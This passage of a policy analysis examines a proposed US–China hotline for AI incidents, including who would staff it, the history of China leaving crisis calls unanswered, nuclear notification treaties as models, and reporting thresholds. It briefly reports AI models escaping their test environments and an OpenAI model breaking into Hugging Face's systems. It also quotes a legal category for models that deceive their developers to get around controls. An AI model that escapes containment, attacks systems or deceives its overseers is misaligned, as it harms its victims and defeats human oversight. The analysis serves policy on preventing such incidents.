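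| A bare call claiming an accident | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| A call with details an attacker would rarely give | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| No call, where the receiver expected a bare one | 12 | 7 | 63% |

Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, how much a message changes the receiver's mind depends on how much likelier an honest caller is to send it than a dishonest one. A government that has had an accident is only one and a half times as likely as an attacker to make a bare call (90% against 60%), because an attacker can easily say "it was an accident" too. It is nine times as likely to make the detailed call (90% against 10%).

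So the message has to include details that would hurt an attacker if shared. True details are not enough, because an attacker knows which servers the attack is coming from and could name a few to sound helpful. But an attacker would be reluctant to explain how to block the program, or to promise that all its traffic will stop at three o'clock and keep that promise, because either would end the attack. Such a message also helps the receiver's engineers, even if its officials still doubt the story.

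These are often the details a government most wants to keep secret. In the router example, the best proof of good faith would be the flaw itself. Suppose an honest government is willing to share such details in only 50 of every 100 accidents, and makes a bare call in another 40. A detailed call would still be reassuring, with about an 8% chance of an attack. But if attackers make bare calls half the time, the chance of an attack after a bare call would now be 35%, up from 30% before the call. An honest government that withheld the details to protect a secret would therefore look slightly more guilty after calling than before.

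Silence looks even worse, since the chance of an attack in the table more than doubles when an expected call does not come. But a government may be silent because it doesn't yet know about its own accident, and a sensible receiver would allow for that. The suspicion silence creates is also a reason to make a quick first call, even when the caller has nothing to add, as long as the details follow.

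The same call would reassure the receiver much less when relations were already bad, which is when the two sides would need it most. If the two countries were already close to war over Taiwan, for example, the receiver might start by thinking an attack 70% likely. The bare call would then lower that estimate only to about 61%, and the detailed one to about 21%.

### Warnings between rivals

Supporters reply that governments have exchanged warnings for decades without trusting each other. In the middle of the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to report nuclear accidents, and Godek and Elmgren point to the talks on safety at sea that the American and Chinese armed forces have kept up. The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest is enough. The Communist Party would want to be warned about a rogue AI because chaos across China could threaten its hold on power,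 and it probably thinks such a system is more likely to come from a hurried American lab than from a Chinese one.

Ruhl gives an example from 2020, when US defense officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly used the military line to tell his Chinese counterpart that if the United States were going to attack, he would call ahead. No one outside the Chinese command knows whether this reassured anyone there. The call itself gave little evidence of American intentions, since a general planning a surprise attack might well say the same. But the Chinese could compare Milley's assurance with what American forces were doing, and no attack came.

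The sceptics answer that these precedents don't transfer easily to AI. McGuire points out that negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments, and that China's leaders have no such experience. China has also left crisis calls unanswered. Kimmel's small survey suggests that people who have negotiated with China share some of this pessimism. He asked seven former US officials to rate twelve possible subjects for AI talks, and they thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two. Six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety were more hopeful about nearly all the subjects. Both groups came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so the results are only suggestive.

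Mallaby told The Wire China that he had heard the point about Cuba from friends in the Biden administration, and was surprised when people raised AI safety unprompted during his eight-day visit to China. He mostly met academics and people from technology companies, not the officials who would have to report an accident. But Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has recently singled out the loss of control over technology as a concern. The Hugging Face attack has also given both governments a real case to study, one far less dangerous than the 1962 crisis.

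A shared fear would make Beijing want to receive warnings. Sending them is harder, because the sender embarrasses itself and gives up a secret, while much of the benefit goes to a rival. The Soviet Union and the United States each had reason to send a warning because the other might otherwise have fired nuclear missiles. An AI accident gives the system's owner the same motive only if the owner thinks the other side will notice the damage, mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

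## Who would answer the call, and whether they would

Kahn's question of who would answer the call is partly about organization, since neither government has named the office that would handle the line. It is also about whether China would answer promptly. China has had hotlines with the United States since 1998 and has several times left American callers waiting.

### What is known about staffing

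On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public materials did not identify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Staffing the channel is harder when its duties are undefined. An office that only has to log a message and pass it on needs a few duty officers, but one that has to help stop a runaway system needs engineers and the power to give orders to companies.

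The best clue to who would answer the call is who has led the talks. In May Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. He has spoken for the American side since, even about AI in military decisions. His counterpart in New York was Vice Premier He Lifeng, and China's commerce ministry promised to follow up through the same trade mechanism.

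If nothing changes, the channel belongs to the two trade teams. But the people who negotiate a hotline often hand it to someone else. For example, diplomats signed the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow, but the American teleprinter went to the Pentagon.

### The candidates

A good host for the hotline would have access to the country's leader, enough technical knowledge to understand a message about a misbehaving model, and staff on duty around the clock. The table compares the main candidates. Its entries are judgments based on each body's public duties, because neither government has published a plan.

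| Body | Authority | Technical knowledge | Cover at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | High: Bessent leads the talks and has power over banks | Good on payments, thin on AI models | Not set up as a crisis desk |
| US State Department | Runs diplomacy, but has had a small public part in the 2026 AI talks | Some, in its technology offices | Yes |
| US National Security Council | High: works for the president and coordinates the agencies | A small policy staff | Yes, through the White House Situation Room |
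| US Commerce Department's AI testing center | Low: tests models but cannot give orders | High | No known crisis desk |
| US "AI Force" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| He Lifeng's trade team | High: he is a vice premier | Economic rather than technical | No known crisis desk |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Speaks for the government, but party leaders decide | Low | Yes, for diplomatic emergencies |
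| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates public AI services | High on civilian models | Probably, through the national computer emergency team |
| Chinese industry ministry | Oversees telecom companies | High on networks | Probably |
| Chinese public security ministry | Commands the police | High on cybercrime | Yes |
| People's Liberation Army | Answers to Xi as head of the party's military commission | High on its own systems | Yes |

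The Treasury would be well placed to handle Kahn's example of an AI that attacks banks, because its officials already deal with the people who would have to slow payments, but it would be poorly placed to handle a stray military drone. It also imposes sanctions on Chinese companies and negotiates tariffs with Beijing, so a Chinese official might fear that the Treasury would later use an admission as a bargaining point.

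The people in Washington best able to judge a technical message probably work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, has tested both Chinese and American models. But Bessent had publicly described differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions, and he had to play them down after Shenzhen, AsiaOne reported. A hotline that needs Commerce's staff and the Treasury's authority would depend on the two secretaries getting along.

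The State Department has the most relevant experience. Since 1988 it has run a round-the-clock center that exchanges formal notices with Moscow about missiles and other arms. Its staff know how to receive a message in a fixed format, get it translated and find the right official. The Situation Room could do the same work closer to the president, but the administration sharply cut the National Security Council's staff in 2025. Someone could still wake the national security adviser, who would have fewer specialists to ask what the message meant.

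Kahn asked in a newsletter who would answer the call, and noted that Trump had just created the AI Force. No public statement gives it a role in the channel. It could become a candidate if it gets a night shift and a mandate to deal with foreign governments, but as a new body it would first have to establish itself with the agencies it needed to call.

The simplest American arrangement would be for an existing desk, at the State Department or in the White House Situation Room, to answer the call and then telephone the relevant experts. It would call the testers at Commerce about an AI model, the Treasury about a bank, and the Pentagon about a drone. Bessent could remain the channel's political sponsor without being responsible for answering calls.

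### Finding the right desk in Beijing

The choice in Beijing is harder because knowledge and authority are more separate there. In early 2024, Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* described the Cyberspace Administration as China's leading AI regulator, with no clear U.S. counterpart. The United States still has no agency with the same job. If Beijing picked the Cyberspace Administration, Washington would have to pair it with either a testing center that has no power to regulate or a more powerful department that knows less about models.

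The Cyberspace Administration also censors the Chinese internet. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Axios that the United States was "not going to help Beijing red-team their censorship systems". A technical note on why a model ignored its safeguards could help the agency test those systems, so American officials would probably be more willing to send one to engineers elsewhere in the Chinese government.

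The industry ministry could press telecom operators to cut connections, which would matter in the first days of an escape. The public security ministry has investigators and has already handled the Chinese side of a hotline on cybercrime. A message about a weapon would naturally go to the army, and an American defense secretary would be likely to call China's defense minister. But the minister handles relations with foreign armed forces, does not command troops, and would have to ask others what happened.

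All of these bodies wait for the party leadership on anything that could affect relations with the United States. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumor that China might send Cai Qi to lead its side of the AI talks. Cai sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, and they worried that his presence would make the first meeting political rather than technical. That is a fair worry for a discussion of testing methods, but his political standing would be an advantage for a hotline, because he also runs the party office that handles Xi's paperwork and few people could put a message in front of Xi faster.

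He Lifeng led the delegation in the end. As a vice premier, he can also reach Xi, but much of the channel's value would depend on a deputy who could explain the message to He first. No such deputy has a public role in the channel.

### When the delegations did not match

The two governments sent people with different jobs to their first formal talks on AI risk, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials led by Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

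The discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, as can easily happen when technical experts meet diplomats. An expert who asks how the other side tests a model for dangerous knowledge gets no useful answer from a diplomat sent with instructions about export controls. When the diplomat raises those controls, the expert has no authority to discuss them. Both can leave believing that the other side avoided the subject. After the discussion, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

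The same mismatch on a hotline would delay the response by hours. Suppose an American engineer writes to ask whether an escaped Chinese model can copy itself without its developer's servers. A technical officer could answer, or find someone who could. A diplomat might reply that China attaches great importance to AI safety, which would not answer the question.

MacCarthy and Schonander want both governments to send senior officials along with experts, and they warn that the mismatch at Geneva could recur. Their remedy assumes that the wrong people went to Geneva because of poor planning. McGuire's account suggests instead that Beijing sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about chips. If he is right, sending different people would not have made the meeting succeed. It would also mean that if Beijing chose engineers for the new channel, that would be good evidence that its aims have changed.

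In New York in 2026, a treasury secretary met a vice premier. They were well matched in rank and both handle the economy, but neither is an AI specialist. The analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, had warned that political authority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise into the room".

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

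One agreement followed the Geneva dialogue. President Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva dialogue with producing this agreement.

MacCarthy and Schonander describe it more cautiously. They argue that each government already thought it a good idea, for its own reasons, to keep the decision in human hands, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their account, the governments negotiated only when and where to announce this. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a possible model for later understandings on AI.

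A declaration of this kind is a poor model for a hotline, though, because it needs nobody on duty and neither side has to do anything for the other. Sheehan had suggested the same commitment to Axios months before Geneva, calling it "not a huge sacrifice" but meaningful as a symbol. The understanding on humans in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen is of the same type.

Sheehan also told Axios that talks help officials make contacts and learn whom to call when something goes wrong, a benefit that fits the new channel much better. Building those contacts takes repeated meetings between the same people, and the Geneva talks had no second round. Chhabra and Center represented the Biden administration there, so a Chinese official who had kept their numbers would not have known whom to call in 2026.

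The restart was also slow. In May 2026 Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after eighteen. Although the delay did not disrupt the diplomatic calendar, it shows that an agreement between the two presidents does not by itself get officials to meet.

### Who picked up, from 1999 to 2023

Ruhl lists two publicly known crisis lines between the United States and China: a link between the capitals set up in 1998 and a military telephone link added in 2008. The first faced a hard test within a year.

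On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had picked the wrong building because of faulty information. Chinese officials did not believe it. President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologize, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, even though the two leaders already had a hotline. Of the recorded cases, this is the closest to what supporters of an AI hotline have in mind, a real accident that looked like an attack.

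On 1 April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that the Chinese were sometimes hard to get on the phone when there were very difficult issues. China said that the American plane had turned suddenly into the fighter, and demanded an apology, but the United States said that the fighter had flown dangerously close. China released the 24 crew members after 11 days, when the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that his government was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorized landing.

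The US and Chinese defense ministries signed the agreement for a defense telephone link in February 2008, after years of American requests, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April. The link gave each side a number to dial but did not oblige the other to answer. Because it requires 48 hours' notice, it works more like a way to schedule a call. General Milley did get through in 2020 with his assurance that no surprise attack was coming.

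When Xi and President Obama agreed in September 2015 not to support the hacking of trade secrets, they also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline. The hotline was meant for taking a matter to higher officials when one country had asked for help with an investigation and got a poor response. The US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security led the American side, opposite China's minister of public security. In October 2017, under Trump, the two governments promised to keep using the hotline, but the talks that supported it then lapsed. There is no publicly known case of it calming a crisis. It is still the closest precedent for an AI channel in subject matter, and it suggests that a hotline can formally remain in place after the officials who understood it have stopped meeting.

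**The suspended contacts, August 2022.** Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. China cancelled talks between theater commanders, defense policy talks and meetings on military safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on climate change and on fighting drugs and several kinds of crime. The Chinese defense ministry held the United States wholly responsible for the tension and said that communication required sincerity. The White House called the suspension irresponsible but said some channels between senior officials remained open. Xi and Biden did not agree to restore the military contacts until November 2023.

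On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. Immediately after the shootdown, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defense ministry said on 9 February that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue.

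The 2023 Chinese balloon deserves more attention in the AI debate than it gets, because it was an unmanned machine that went where it should not have, and China said this was an accident. China gave that explanation on 3 February, after the Pentagon had made the balloon public, so it sounded like an excuse. General Milley later said that strong winds might have pushed the balloon off course. A message from Beijing before the balloon reached American airspace, giving its position and likely path, would have been far easier to believe.

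### Unwilling or unable to answer

Ruhl writes that China has a history of ignoring crisis lines. The two main explanations suggest different remedies.

One explanation for unanswered calls is that China chooses not to answer for political reasons. Chinese leaders treat contact, especially military contact, as something the United States wants and must earn by good behavior, so they withhold it to show anger or to punish Washington. Some Chinese officers have also compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. They argue that if American forces can count on a phone call to limit the damage, they will keep coming close to China's coast.

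The second explanation is that nobody who hears the phone is allowed to answer it. A Chinese duty officer who says "that was our mistake" has taken a position on a dispute with the United States before the leadership has discussed it, and may be punished if the leadership takes another, so it is safer to say nothing. The party's leaders also need time to gather reports from agencies that may be protecting themselves. To US officials, the resulting silence looks the same as a deliberate refusal to answer.

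The cases of 2022 and 2023 fit the first explanation much better, because the leadership was evidently able to decide who could talk to whom. In 2022, officials drafted and approved the foreign ministry's list within days. In the 2023 balloon case, the defense ministry gave its reason for refusing, and other contacts continued. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke by phone to China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, the day before the shootdown and met him in Munich two weeks after it.

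The first hours after the 2001 collision fit the second explanation. Beijing had little to gain from silence then, since it held the plane and the crew and could have stated its demands at once. The week of silence in 1999 is harder to explain. Jiang probably needed time to settle a position with his colleagues and also refused an apology that he thought insincere while crowds were attacking American diplomatic buildings.

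What the caller offered may matter as much as either explanation. In 2020 Milley had information that Chinese commanders badly wanted, and they took his call. In 2023 Austin wanted to discuss a shootdown that had been widely watched, so Wei gave up nothing by refusing. In 2001 American diplomats were asking for their crew back. If this pattern holds, China would be fairly likely to answer an American warning that an American model was loose in Chinese networks, because ignoring it would only hurt China. It would be much less likely to answer a question about whether a Chinese model was attacking American banks, because an honest reply might require an admission that the officer on duty could not make.

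These cases are few, and the Milley call was arranged in advance and took place when nobody had yet been hurt. But they suggest that whether a call is answered depends on which side is being blamed.

The US duty officer would answer, but might have no more freedom to speak than the Chinese one. Trump has changed his tone on AI risk several times this year, and no official would want to confirm an American accident to China before finding out what the president thought. In *Why the Trump-Xi relationship may be the weakest link in US-China ties*, Magnier (2026) reported in June that analysts saw institutional channels shrinking, leaving diplomacy too reliant on the two leaders' rapport. A hotline that depended on that rapport would be least reliable when relations were bad, which is when it would be most needed.

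### The military talks of autumn 2026

Xinhua reported that at the September summit the two militaries also promised each other a memorandum on crisis communication. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, described this as an agreement to speed up work already under way and said the Chinese statement gave few details.

A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the Chinese military's international cooperation office, led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America. They are the right people to write a procedure, but neither could decide in a crisis whether to follow it.

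The two accounts of the meeting differ in emphasis. The Pentagon mentioned additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Chen Xi, a spokesperson for the Chinese defense ministry, spoke of carrying out what the presidents had agreed, avoiding miscalculation and managing differences, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Chen's emphasis on the relationship over equipment and procedures fits the view that Beijing sees contact as a product of good relations rather than a safeguard against bad ones, though one press statement is weak evidence.

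Chen also called it the group's fourth meeting. The two militaries held a first meeting on crisis communications in October 2020. If the Chinese count starts there, the group has met four times in six years, although the Pentagon calls the talks annual.

The memorandum was still unsigned in mid-November. The Russian magazine Profil, in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit, but no report of that summit mentions a signing. If the sources are right, Washington caused this delay, although it has complained for twenty years that Beijing will not talk.

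More routine talks went ahead on time, even though the new American chip rule was two days old when they began. From 18 to 20 November, the two militaries met in Shanghai under their maritime safety agreement, reviewed how well their ships and aircraft had followed the rules for close encounters, and exchanged ideas for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

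China cancelled this same series of meetings in August 2022. Godek and Elmgren want to model the AI channel on it because it has lasted for decades, but it lasted by stopping during a crisis and resuming later. An interruption like that is tolerable for an annual review of seamanship, but an emergency line would be useless if it stopped during a crisis.

### What an AI line could do better

Some of the old failures have practical remedies. The easiest to fix is having nobody there to answer. With a roster of named officers and a daily test message, each side would know within a day if the other had stopped answering, preferably before a crisis. The line to Moscow was tested every hour for the same purpose. The new line should also require no notice before a call.

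The leaders of both countries could approve a short reply in advance for officers who are afraid to speak without permission. Without admitting anything, the officer would state when the message arrived, that engineers are looking at it, and that another message will follow within two hours. A Chinese officer who sent this reply would be obeying an instruction rather than taking a risk. This would have helped in 2001, at least for the first few hours. The substantive answer would still have to come from the officer's superiors.

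Written messages would also help. When Wei refused Austin's call in 2023, the two exchanged no information. A written warning would arrive even if the receiver didn't want to talk, and somebody would almost certainly read it. That is enough for a simple warning, such as a list of affected servers. Writing would help less with a joint response, because the sender would lose the chance to ask questions.

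Who runs the line could also affect whether it survives a quarrel. The contacts China cut off in 2022 included climate talks and police cooperation, but not trade talks, so a civilian channel is not necessarily safer than a military one. This is the best argument for leaving the channel with Bessent and He, since both governments have usually wanted to keep their economic negotiators talking. But that would not protect the channel in a quarrel about trade itself, and the Chinese commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The two governments would do better to state in writing that the channel stays open when other contacts close. China could still cut it off, but it would be breaking a specific commitment and could not present the silence as one more cancelled meeting.

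The old lines also lacked practice. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese experts quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, suggested that the countries hold joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios and agree on terminology. An exercise would quickly expose a mismatch like the one in Geneva, because a diplomat who received a practice message about a model's behavior would have to find an engineer. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported incident reporting and crisis communication the same month, provided they were reciprocal. She warned that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone. China would probably decline a procedure that the Americans had already finished, so the two sides should write the exercises together.

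None of this would make Beijing answer if Xi had decided against it. A daily test and an approved reply remove the excuses for silence, but Beijing could still refuse to answer as a punishment. If an American accident killed Chinese sailors during a confrontation over Taiwan, the leadership might well close the line, as it closed others in 2022, and American warnings would go unanswered when the most lives depended on them. Ruhl sees the past silences as all the more reason to build a habit of using hotlines, as the Soviet Union and the United States did after the Cuban crisis. He may be right, but they built that habit because the crisis had frightened both leaderships.

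Better design would not settle disputes about fault either. In 2001 the two governments had plenty of contact after the first day and still spent eleven days arguing over an apology. An officer can report that a program is loose without accepting blame for it, and the standard form for messages should keep the report separate from any admission of fault. The receiving government may still insist on an apology before it cooperates.

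The officer on duty may also not know about secret military programs. If the line ends at the Cyberspace Administration and the runaway agent belongs to the Chinese military, the officer might quickly and sincerely reply that no Chinese system is involved. An American testing center could make the same mistake about a secret Pentagon program. A quick wrong answer could do more damage than silence, because the other government would think it was a lie when it learned the truth. Each desk needs a contact in its own armed forces who is cleared to know about such programs. Until that contact replies, the officer should say only that the message has arrived.

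## What would have to be reported, and whether governments would know in time

An officer on the AI line can send a warning only after learning that something has gone wrong and deciding that it is serious enough to report. A reporting threshold would settle in advance how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, but Washington and Beijing have not published one. Even a good threshold would not help if the AI system's owner had not noticed the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

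### Why a line needs a threshold

Suppose a Chinese company finds that one of its AI agents has logged in to a few dozen American websites with passwords it found online. Nobody has lost money, and the company has shut the agent down. A Chinese official might call Washington to maintain good relations, or say nothing to avoid embarrassment. If the official did call, the American officer would have to guess whether China was reporting such a small incident to hide something worse. If the two governments had agreed on a threshold for reporting, both sides would know beforehand whether such an incident required a call.

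A threshold also lets a government draw a conclusion when no call comes, which it can do only if it knows when the other government should have called.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. If it is too low, the officers on each side will receive so many reports that they may overlook the one that matters, and companies will resent revealing a little about their models each time. If it is too high, the first report will concern a disaster that everyone can already see.

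The only public hint about what would have to be reported is Bessent's remark in September that the US proposal concerned incidents related to national security. That limits the kind of incident but doesn't set a minimum severity. A failed login at a missile base is related to national security, while the collapse of a private hospital's records might not be.

Christopher LaRoche made this criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear and other man-made dangers. According to EconoTimes, he cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. He also thought they lacked a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

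His point about responses deserves more attention. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model was loose in Chinese networks, Chinese engineers might sensibly cut some of their outside links. American officers who saw those links go down could mistake this for the first step of a Chinese attack, even if the two governments had agreed on the call itself.

A threshold is also of little use if officers cannot tell whether an event has crossed it, and Elmgren and Koh list expertise among the things the existing lines lack.

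The fullest list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, which published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China–US AI dialogue discuss in November?") soon after the Washington summit. It called on the two governments to settle which events they must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what happens if one doesn't comply. They would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviors amount to a serious loss of control. The account also argued that the arrangement could not remain a verbal promise.

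Yuyuan Tantian also quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that the negotiators had had very little time, and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. That would explain why the September texts contain so little detail. Yuyuan Tantian often reflects official thinking, but its list is not a Chinese negotiating position, and neither government has publicly adopted it.

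Chinese state media's question about non-compliance is surprising, given how often Beijing has left American calls unanswered. But the duty might have fallen mainly on Washington at first, because the escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all American companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that the United States and China start with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). They would exchange limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, before trying to negotiate what each must disclose. At the same event, Matt Sheehan hoped the November talks would produce a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders or might.

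Chan's approach could begin at once, whereas talks about definitions might last for years. It would also produce examples. James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China who spoke at the same event, thought arms control was the wrong model for AI, partly because the data for such negotiations don't exist. Yuyuan Tantian argued similarly for mandatory reports, saying that without a record of cases nobody can work out how the risks develop.

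But under selective sharing, as under any voluntary scheme, governments will leave out the hardest cases. A sensible compromise would be to require each side to report a short list of events and let it decide whether to report anything else.

### Two nuclear agreements

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Ruhl proposes as a model, has a similar structure. It required each country to report any incident that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and to try to make the weapon harmless.

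A lesser-known duty in the agreement may suit AI better. Each country had to tell the other immediately about unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that saw something odd could therefore report it without knowing who was responsible. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side could inform the other or ask it for information.

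The other model came after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, in Soviet Ukraine, early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactor. Swedish officials questioned Moscow, and the Soviet news agency announced the accident that evening.

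Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China joined it within a few years. It applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to escape, across a border and could affect safety in another country. The country where the accident happened must notify countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog.

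The table sets both agreements beside the September texts, using Yuyuan Tantian's questions and one more, about who must be told.

| Question | 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | September 2026 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and strange signals on warning systems, if they could lead to nuclear war | Accidents that send, or may send, dangerous radioactive material into another country | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition |
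| How soon? | Immediately | "Forthwith", with further details promptly | Nothing |
| What information? | No list | Time, place, nature and likely cause, what has escaped, the weather, and protective measures | Nothing |
| Who must be told? | The other party | Every country that is or may be affected, and the UN agency | The other party |
| What if a country stays silent? | No penalty, though the parties may consult | No penalty, though other members can start a dispute procedure that some have opted out of | Nothing |

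Neither of the older agreements sets a penalty for failing to report. If Beijing insisted on penalties, it would be asking for more than Moscow and Washington ever agreed to over nuclear weapons.

On the day the Shenzhen summit opened, Al-Sayed (2026) noted in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people also often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up these centers in 1987. Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, she thought the model could work for AI if the American and Chinese presidents avoided its limitations. The American center, which the State Department runs around the clock, mostly exchanges notices that other agreements require. A US–China center for AI would have no such agreements behind it until the two governments wrote some.

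### Why AI accidents are easier to hide

An AI agreement could easily copy several of the convention's terms. It could use the words "likely to" so that a government would call before the damage crossed the border. It could also keep the rule that a first notice gives only what is known and that updates follow, which would suit AI accidents well because engineers may need weeks to find the cause.

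The convention's great advantage is that attempts to conceal a radioactive release tend to fail. Wind carries the particles abroad, where instruments can measure them, and the mix of elements shows what kind of source they came from. A government that expects its neighbors to find out has a strong reason to report the release first.

Governments cannot check on each other's AI as they can on each other's missiles. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, while algorithms are much harder to count, and it is harder still to discover everything one can do. A model that escapes its test environment but is caught before it gets out of the company's systems leaves no trace abroad.

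An AI that attacks someone leaves traces in the victim's records, but these may show what it did without showing who owns it. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still didn't know which model had carried them out. It didn't even know whether the model was a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open one that anyone can download. In 1986, by contrast, Swedish experts could work out within hours that the radiation had probably come from the Soviet Union.

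Governments could also have less time to react to an AI incident. The radioactive cloud from Chernobyl took about two days to reach Sweden. American and Chinese experts who take part in unofficial talks warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

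The duty in the 1971 agreement to report strange signals deserves more attention than the duty to report one's own accidents, because the victim of an AI attack is often the first to know about it and has less to be ashamed of.

### From the company to the government

Private companies run most advanced models, so a government usually learns of an accident only if a company tells it. The best-known American rule on reporting such accidents is a California state law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

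It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and the bar is high. The law lists four kinds:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- death or injury caused by a loss of control
- actual harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

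According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). It reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which takes these reports through its cybersecurity center (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains the procedure). State officials may forward reports to the federal government, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security when they do, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website. The public has no right to see the reports. The law sets a deadline for the company to report to the state, but none for the state to forward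 the report to the federal government.

Congress has not required AI companies to report such incidents to the federal government. An executive order by President Biden required them to tell the government about their largest training runs, and in 2024 Ruhl suggested that Washington and Beijing also notify each other of such runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks in general requires companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours, although the duty depends on a detailed regulation that the government's cybersecurity agency postponed in 2025. The duty falls on victims, so a power company would have to tell Washington about an intrusion, but the law doesn't require the developer of the intruding model to report anything.

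China's deadlines are much shorter. Under Cyberspace Administration rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report an incident in the top three of four severity grades, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A leak of personal data on a million people is enough to reach the lowest reportable grade. For the most serious incidents, the provincial office then has an hour to inform the national one. A company that doesn't yet know the cause must report what it knows and add the rest later.

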